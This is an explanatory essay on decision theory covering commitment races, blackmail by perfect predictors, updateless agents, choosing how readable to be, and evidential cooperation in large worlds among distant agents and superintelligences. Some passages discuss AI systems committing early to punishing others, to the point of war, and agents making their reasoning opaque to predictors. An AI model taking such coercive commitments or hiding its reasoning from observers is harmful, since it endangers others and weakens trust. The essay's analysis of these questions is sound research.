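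But some drivers may never yield, whatever they predict. If a fraction *c* of drivers never yield and the rest predict perfectly, Alice expects 3(1 − *c*) dollars if she never yields and $1 if she is willing to. Never yielding is better if *c* is below two thirds. Macé and colleagues make a crash ten times as bad as yielding, and with their payoffs Alice should be willing to yield if more than one driver in ten never yields.

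### The race to commit first

If both drivers can learn about each other, each wants to be the one who stands firm while the other gives in. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents to commit as early as possible. His argument concerns agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, so whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

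Who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it commits, not on clock time. Suppose Bob works out in 2020 that Alice will commit herself in 2030 without looking at what he has done. Although Bob acts ten years earlier, he has to adapt to Alice's commitment.

Thinking for longer can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev devised. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. If the agent had committed to writing 5 whatever it foresaw, a human who knew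 this would also have written 5.

Committing early is risky, however. Suppose that before learning anything about each other, Alice and Bob can each either commit to driving on or wait. If only one commits, that driver gets $3, and the other yields and gets $1. If both wait and then both yield, they get $2 each. If both commit, they crash. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the drivers face the same problem one step earlier, when they know less.

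Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently, so when they meet years later, they are locked into a war. One considers it bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained.

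These can clash. Suppose Alice and Bob can share $100, but Bob can use at most $50 of it. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If each has committed to the solution that favours them, Alice demands $66.67 and Bob demands $50, for a total of $116.67. Each thinks their own demand is fair and has committed to punishing the other for asking too much.

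Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could fail to foresee such an outcome, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. He answers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats by arguing that software could bind itself by changing its own code, may be able to make credible commitments more easily, and may be less deterred by a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

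Similarity between agents could slow the race to commit first. If Bob is a near-copy of Alice and she follows EDT, committing early is evidence that he will too, so she expects $0.30 from committing and $1.90 from waiting. The danger is greater between agents who can predict each other but reason differently.

### Proposed remedies

One danger of committing early is that the agent may not yet have thought of something important. Macé and colleagues propose that when an updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include that possibility. It should then follow whichever of its remaining policies would have been best under the revised prior.

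Suppose Alice has committed to driving on, and it has never occurred to her that some drivers don't yield to anyone. When she sees Bob driving on, she realises that he may be one of them. If she decides that she should have considered such drivers likely enough from the start, she yields, and may avoid a crash. But a normal predictor can foresee this and drive on in order to make her think of such drivers. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this sort of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

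*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, originally proposed a simpler remedy, that an agent should not simulate the other until it has committed itself. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is that when both sides race to commit, the proposal can keep a slight overlap between their commitments from escalating into disaster.

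Another approach is to make conflict less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, pursues this in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off if they all adopt it. For example, Alice and Bob might fit foam bumpers to their cars and promise to drive exactly as they would have without the bumpers. A crash then does less damage, but the benefit depends on neither of them becoming more willing to risk one. The agenda also examines what could lock agents out of such improvements, so early choices still need care.

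### Blackmail by a predictor

Threats also depend on each side learning something about the other. Under the no-prediction assumption, Bob can't observe whether Alice has refused his demand, so he can't make his punishment depend on her refusal. His message can't give her evidence that he will punish her either, because she can't observe anything that correlates with that choice.

In Soares and Fallenstein's basic example, a researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy AI agent and can predict its actions perfectly. The researcher has a virus that will cost the two of them $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million, and deploys it only after becoming confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus, but would not deploy it against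 an agent that would refuse to pay.

Suppose the prediction is right with probability *a*, and the researcher deploys the virus whenever the agent is predicted to pay. An agent that pays loses 100*a* million dollars on average, and one that refuses loses 150(1 − *a*) million. Refusing is better if *a* is above 0.6. At 90 percent accuracy, refusing reduces the average loss from $90 million to $15 million.

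If the researcher knew only what fraction of such agents pay, deploying the virus would still be profitable on average whenever that fraction was above 60 percent. Agents that refuse would then face the virus as often as agents that pay, so a policy of refusing deters only a blackmailer who can predict it.

A CDT agent that expects this threat would change itself to refuse, if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code. In *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to change itself, and the researcher takes that chance into account when deciding whether to deploy the virus.

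The CDT agent leaves itself as it is, because nothing it does now can affect what the researcher infers from the old code, and if the virus comes, refusing would lose it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that in one version, it would pay up to $49 million to prevent the change. A CDT agent would still pay in retro blackmail under any decision rule it would choose to adopt after its creation.

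What an updateful EDT agent does depends on what it knows, as it did with successors. Before it learns whether the researcher has deployed the virus, it turns itself into an agent that refuses to pay, because doing so is evidence that the researcher foresaw this and did not deploy it. If it is still updateful when it finds the virus in place, it pays.

Soares and Fallenstein favour updateless decision theory (UDT). Besides being updateless, a UDT agent assumes that every run of its algorithm, including any the researcher uses to predict it, will give the same output, so it refuses to pay. An updateless version of CDT also refuses in the basic case, but it pays in retro blackmail because it still treats the run inside the prediction as independent.

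A different trick works on EDT agents but not on CDT agents. In *evidential blackmail*, an agent faces a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all of this in the request but doesn't reveal which situation applies.

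An updateful EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying doesn't make a scandal any less likely. An agent that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an average of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average.

| | Basic case, virus in place | Retro blackmail, virus in place | Evidential blackmail |
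|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| **Updateful EDT** | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| **Updateless CDT** | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| **UDT** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

UDT's advantage depends on which blackmailers it meets. Some might deploy the virus whatever they predict, like the drivers who never yield. If the others predict perfectly, refusing still loses less on average than giving in, as long as fewer than two thirds of blackmailers deploy it regardless.

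### An agent that simulates its predictor

Extra computing power can hurt an agent even if its predictor isn't hostile. Suppose Alice faces Newcomb's boxes and can simulate the predictor exactly, while the predictor has less computing power and relies on a general understanding of how she makes decisions. After Alice learns the forecast from her simulation, she regards the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that she will reason like this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. She gets $1,000, while an agent that predictably takes only the opaque box without running the simulation gets $1,000,000.

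This resembles looking inside the box, except that Alice learns the contents by calculation. To avoid the problem, an updateless agent has to ignore some results of its own reasoning as well as some of its observations.

One way to do this is to choose a policy early, as *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes. The agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy for using whatever it later works out, and then thinks for longer. Suppose Alice has an hour to think and the predictor has ten minutes. If she chooses her policy after one minute, she doesn't yet know the forecast, so taking one box looks best. The predictor has time to reproduce that minute of reasoning, so it fills the box. The same method leads an agent to refuse evidential blackmail, because the chance of a scandal is the same under either policy.

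Nobody has a principled way to decide when Alice should choose. If she chooses too early, her beliefs are too crude to support a sensible policy, but if she waits too long, she already knows the forecast. In a comment on the proposal, Martín Soto argues that this trade-off has no general solution, because to know which information to avoid, Alice would need to have thought about it already or be lucky in her prior. In reply to another comment, abramdemski warns that an AI system that ignores too much could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that takes in too much could miss chances to cooperate.

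### Who should be able to read you

Alice gains from being readable to people who reward cooperation, but may lose from being readable to people who want to exploit her. Parfit's hitchhiker shows how these incentives conflict. Suppose some drivers rescue people who are lost in the desert, while others strand people there to charge them for a rescue. Both kinds of driver read faces perfectly, charge the same price, and rescue or strand only people who will pay.

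Let *f* be the chance that a driver Alice deals with is honest, and suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, as before. With an honest driver, being someone who pays gains her $1,000,000 minus the price. With a hostile driver, it costs her the price, because someone who wouldn't pay would have been safe at home. On average, being someone who pays is worth 1,000,000*f* dollars minus the price. At a price of $1,000, this is positive if more than one driver in a thousand is honest, and at $900,000, if more than nine in ten are.

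Alice wants to pay honest drivers and refuse hostile ones. If she can tell them apart, hostile drivers gain nothing by stranding her, so they have a reason to look honest. If they succeed in looking honest, she may want to hide her willingness to pay, or get rid of it. Hostile predictors therefore give agents a reason to weaken the correlation between what they will do and what others can observe about them.

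Alice has a reason not to hide, because honest drivers look for the same signs as hostile ones. If she makes her face unreadable, or changes her habits so often that her past behaviour reveals nothing, an honest driver can't tell that she will pay and may leave her in the desert. Conditional cooperation depends on the correlation she has weakened. At a price of $1,000, she would give up a rescue worth $999,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000, so hiding makes sense only if hostile drivers are far more common than honest ones.

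Some agents who face a hostile predictor do better when they are predictable. An agent that refuses blackmail loses less as the blackmailer's predictions become more accurate, and a driver in chicken who never yields wants Bob to know it. Hiding is more useful in contests where one player wins by matching the other's move. If Bob wins a dollar from Alice by guessing which hand she has hidden a coin in, any information about her choice helps him, so she does best to pick a hand at random. In chicken, Bob would yield if he were certain that Alice would drive on. But if he can foresee only that she will toss a fair coin to decide whether to yield, yielding and driving on are each worth $1.50 to him.

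Trying to be unpredictable can also damage cooperation that depends on agents reasoning alike. If Alice makes her reasoning strange enough to confuse a forecaster, she may also make it less like Bob's, and so lose her reason to pay him in the one-dollar game.

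## Whether the assumption fits agents who never meet

The no-prediction assumption seems to suit agents in distant parts of the universe, because Alice has no need to hide from someone too far away to receive any signal from her. Finnveden devised the assumption with such agents in mind. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is about these agents. Oesterheld (2017) proposed ECL under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

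### Helping strangers elsewhere in the universe

Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can either give $2 to each of the others or take $5 for herself. The organiser tells them they were picked because they think alike. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by taking the money. But if everyone takes it, each gets only $5, compared with 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone gives.

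Suppose Alice has an influence of d over each of the other 19 players. Giving raises the amount she expects from them by 38d dollars and costs her $5, so an EDT agent gives if d is above 5/38, or about 0.13. With 1,000 players, the threshold would be about 0.0025, so even a weak influence over each player can be enough when there are many players.

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning has few implications on Earth, because we usually have other evidence about what people will do, and our own choices add little to that evidence. The reasoning matters more for beings we can't observe. He argues that we probably live in a universe, or a collection of universes, so vast that it contains many intelligent beings beyond our reach, some of whom think about such games as we do.

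Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little of it remains in your part of the universe. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, someone who cares only about art and interesting things may face the reverse choice. Her world already has plenty of both, and she could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what she values. If she reasons as you do, your choice to help her values is evidence that she helps yours.

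This works only if she cares about what happens in places she will never see, a condition Oesterheld lists among those for cooperation. He also proposes that everyone who cooperates should pursue the same goal, a weighted sum of all their values.

### How ECL differs from acausal trade

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses "acausal trade" to mean that you do something for another agent *on condition that* it does something for you, and each of you may try to simulate the other. In ECL, you rely on the correlation directly, so you don't need a detailed model of the other agent.

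In the discussion below that piece, one contributor gives the extreme example of doing ECL with a rock. This would be possible in principle if you strangely believed the rock was more likely to fall when you chose one act than another, but you probably couldn't trade with the rock, because it can't predict you.

Another contributor doubts that the line between ECL and acausal trade is so clear. Suppose Alice and Bob have always thought alike, but Alice takes up ECL and Bob doesn't. Her new way of reasoning may break the correlation it relies on. She therefore has to consider whether Bob is reasoning the same way about her, which begins to look like the mutual modelling of acausal trade. The contributor also quotes Oesterheld's remark that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge implies the correlation without explicit modelling.

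Under the no-prediction assumption, Alice can think about how Bob reasons, and even about whether he is thinking about her, as long as she doesn't find out which way he will decide. If she works that out, she has information that correlates with his choice, and the assumption fails.

### Inference works at any distance

Like the two space probes, agents who can't reach each other may still be able to predict each other, and a capable agent could do so without a copy of the other's program. A superintelligent machine in a region that no light from Earth will ever reach could study physics and evolution there, simulate how intelligent life develops, and examine how creatures at our stage respond to arguments like Oesterheld's. It would then have a forecast of Alice's behaviour without having received anything from her.

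Such a forecast would violate the condition, just as Bob's simulation of Alice did, because the condition covers any information that correlates with her choice.

The machine wouldn't need to know that Alice exists. A large universe may contain huge numbers of agents like her, and only the number who help matters to the machine. Suppose that either 90 percent or 10 percent of them help, depending on whether such agents find the argument for ECL convincing, and that Alice considers both equally likely. From her point of view, the machine is then 90 percent likely to calculate the higher figure if she helps and 10 percent likely if she doesn't. The figure has the same effect as the schoolteacher's report on whether Alice and Bob were kind. Once the machine knows it, its own choice gives it no further evidence of how much help it will get, although it still can't tell what any particular one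 of these agents will do.

### When only one side can predict

The more capable agent may be able to model the simpler one in detail, while the simpler one can form only a vague idea of what the other will do. The assumption must hold in both directions, so it fails if either agent predicts the other.

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* acknowledges that if distant superintelligences already know what we do, our actions may be fixed from their perspective, which leaves them nothing to influence. An updateful superintelligence in that position has no reason based on similarity to help us. Alice also can't rely on it to reason as she does, because it already knows the other side's choice and so faces a different question from hers.

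It might still reward agents that it expects to be helpful, but then it needs a reason to stick to that rule. One possible reason is that even more capable agents are predicting *its* behaviour, and if it helps the agents it can predict, that is evidence that the more capable agents do the same. This chain has to form a loop, as in the circle of three, or go on forever. Otherwise cooperation fails at every level down to Alice, though it could survive if no agent can tell how close it is to the top.

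*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that updatelessness might help, since an updateless superintelligence could know exactly what Alice does and still cooperate. Otherwise, agents may have to decide when to stop learning about other civilisations. In the discussion, a contributor suggests making future AI systems aware of ECL early, so that they consider it before they weaken their correlations with others. The contributor acknowledges that the loss of correlation might be negligible, or that correlation might not work that way at all.

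### A deal between two groups

Finnveden's formula for when two groups can make a deal helps show where prediction would do damage. In his example, Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Where Alice lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Where Bob lives, both cost $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up.

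Since their options differ, making staples can't be the analogous action for both. Finnveden suggests that the action they share is following a general procedure of looking for a joint policy from which everyone who follows it expects to gain, and then doing their part in it. If each has an influence of 0.1 on whether the other follows this procedure, the earlier test for two people rules out a deal, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 is only 0.06.

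Now suppose the universe contains huge numbers of agents in Alice's position, called clippers, and in Bob's, called staplers. Each agent has an influence of 0.2 on others of its own kind and 0.1 on those of the other kind. If Alice follows the procedure, the paperclips she gives up in her own factory are now negligible. Her main loss is that other clippers are more likely to follow it too, and they will make fewer paperclips.

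Let d(B|A) be a clipper's influence on each stapler and d(A|A) its influence on each other clipper, and define d(A|B) and d(B|B) in the same way for a stapler. Let there be n_A clippers and n_B staplers. Let G_A be the number of paperclips gained for each staple given up, and G_B the number of staples gained for each paperclip given up. Suppose each stapler gives up *k* staples for every paperclip a clipper gives up.

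- Clippers gain if d(B|A) × n_B × *k* × G_A is greater than d(A|A) × n_A.
- Staplers gain if d(A|B) × n_A × G_B is greater than d(B|B) × n_B × *k*.

Some value of *k* satisfies both conditions if and only if the product of the two left-hand sides is greater than the product of the two right-hand sides. The numbers of agents and *k* cancel, which leaves

[d(B|A) / d(A|A)] × [d(A|B) / d(B|B)] × G_A × G_B > 1.

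In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal exists. If there are equally many clippers and staplers, *k* has to be between 2 and 3. Suppose it is 2.5. For every 1,000 agents of each kind, Alice expects to gain 250 paperclips from staplers and lose 200 from other clippers. Bob expects to gain 600 staples and lose 500.

### What prediction does to the deal

Prediction changes the influences but not the prices or the numbers of agents. The formula uses only the ratio of each side's influences, so reducing them by the same factor doesn't change the product. If the staplers learn something that halves their influence on clippers and on each other, the product is still 1.5, provided there are enough agents that what each gives up in its own factory remains negligible.

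The deal is in danger if the staplers can predict the clippers but not each other, as might happen if the staplers were superintelligences and the clippers were at our stage. Then d(A|B) falls while d(B|B) stays at 0.2. Once d(A|B) drops by a third, from 0.1 to about 0.067, no terms will satisfy both sides. If the staplers know exactly how many clippers will help, d(A|B) is zero, and no increase in the clippers' influence on the staplers can compensate. If the staplers could predict only each other, the deal would become easier, because a stapler who followed it would no longer take this as evidence that other staplers were giving up staples too.

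A gap in ability may also weaken the similarity itself. Finnveden says it is an open question whether a rough, good-faith attempt at his procedure is evidence that more sophisticated agents follow a much more advanced version of it.

### Settling on terms without talking

Any *k* between 2 and 3 leaves both groups better off, but clippers do better near 3 and staplers near 2. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which agents must settle on a compromise while uncertain about each other's values and circumstances.

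Finnveden's formula leaves out much of this uncertainty by assuming that everyone knows the influences and the number of agents of each kind. He notes that agents who treat their own existence as evidence may each conclude that their own kind is more common. Suppose clippers think there are twice as many clippers as staplers, and staplers think the reverse. Clippers then require a *k* above 4, and staplers reject any *k* above 1.5. A deal is still possible only if each side overestimates its relative numbers by less than about 22 percent.

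The two sides may disagree about what counts as not cooperating. In an example from *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, another agent can give you $1 at no cost to itself. You might expect it to do so even without cooperation, while it regards giving you nothing as the default. The paper mentions unpublished work arguing that such differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. The paper itself argues that they only reduce the expected benefits, because agents with very different options can still make the same abstract commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with.

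### Do correlated agents want the same things?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL gives humans or early AI systems practical guidance, and thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

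Both influence ratios in Finnveden's formula would then be small. With gain ratios of 6 and 1 and the same influence ratio on each side, cooperation is better only if that influence ratio is above about 0.41, and it is 0.5 in the example. If influence across the groups were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the product would fall to 0.375, and each group would do better to pursue its own values.

A common defence of ECL is that small influences add up. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses Oesterheld's comparison with a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. You can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. Likewise, if you have a small and fairly independent chance of influencing each of many agents, you almost certainly influence some. This answers the worry that ECL is a bet on a remote possibility, but not DiGiovanni's argument, because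 the numbers of agents cancel in the formula. A larger universe multiplies the losses as well as the gains.

Jim's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives a reason to expect low ratios, though he now considers the essay superseded by DiGiovanni's. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, and Jim thinks that correlated decisions also usually come from a shared origin. Agents with a shared origin tend to have similar values too. For example, if Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, she is more likely to be correlated with herself before lunch than with a random believer in superrationality from another part of the universe.

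Jim also considers the correlation fragile. It requires two agents to have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence, and a change of mood might be enough to break it. He concludes that the agents correlated with Alice either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict. He accepts ECL in theory but thinks she should act as she would have without it.

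Oesterheld, by contrast, argues that how well agents reason is largely independent of what they want, so our decisions about whether to cooperate can be correlated with those of agents who have different values. The lunch example doesn't show how large the ratio is, because in a vast universe most of the agents who share Alice's values may also be strangers with a separate origin. If so, the ratio depends on whether shared values make strangers reason more alike, which nobody has measured.

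The abstract commitment is meant to avoid such fragile links, but a contributor to the discussion of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* doubts that a person can make it. Suppose Alice resolves today to help a broad range of values, and next year she gets a chance to do so by giving up some of what she values herself. Her choice next year may be evidence only about agents in a similar concrete situation, not about everyone who made a similar resolution. As with successors, it matters whether the evidence is her resolution or her later choice. She could try to change her own values, for instance by spending time with people who have different ones, but the more specific her method, the fewer distant agents will be doing anything analogous.

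If decisions are as fragile as Jim thinks, Alice would also be harder to predict. A distant superintelligence might have to reproduce her mood to know what she will choose. But it could still estimate how many agents like her will help, which is the figure it needs.

Estimates of how much ECL matters are mostly informal. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* reports that Oesterheld, in conversation, estimated that acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as multiplying the resources behind them by 1.5 to 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on ECL by the center and others, and notes that ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

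### What more thinking can reveal

Martín Soto argues that more thought might not settle how strongly distant agents are correlated. An agent learns to judge correlations through rules of thumb, which it improves by testing them on questions whose answers it can check, such as whether a mathematical statement is true. But as in the earlier disagreements about d, half of each judgement about correlation is never tested, so two agents could be equally good at mathematics and still judge correlations differently.

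Suppose Alice decides against making a cooperative commitment because she judges that Bob would respond badly. Bob would have cooperated, and he is surprised that she didn't commit. Neither has made a prediction that events proved wrong, so they could keep missing such chances. Even talking might not help. If Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut", he still has to judge what this reveals about how she will act, and he may judge it differently from her. Agents could learn more by occasionally cooperating at random, but random choices can also disrupt cooperation that already works.

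Some of these disagreements don't matter in Finnveden's formula. If clippers think all their influences are twice as strong as staplers would say, the clippers' ratio is unchanged. Disagreement about the ratio is more serious. Suppose clippers assume that everyone's ratio is 0.5 and act on a deal in which *k* is 2.5. If the staplers' ratio is 0.25, they won't accept a *k* above 1.5, so they keep making staples while the clippers give up paperclips and get nothing in return.

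Soto expects the most successful rules of thumb to be similar enough for superintelligences to coordinate, if coordination is their only aim. He puts the chance that they fail because their rules of thumb are too different at about 20 percent.

Further thought can also reveal so much that an agent can predict the other's choice. Finnveden ruled this out by stipulation when he modeled reflection as pressing a button. Soto imagines two agents who disagree about how strongly their choice is linked to a third agent's, and he avoids the problem by supposing that the third is far too complex for them to predict. That is reasonable when humans are thinking about a superintelligence, but not when the roles are reversed.

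In real research, the strength of a link may not be as easy to separate from the other agent's choice as it was with the buttons. Soto points out that, to learn a good rule for judging correlations, an agent may have to study facts that also settle the other agent's choice.
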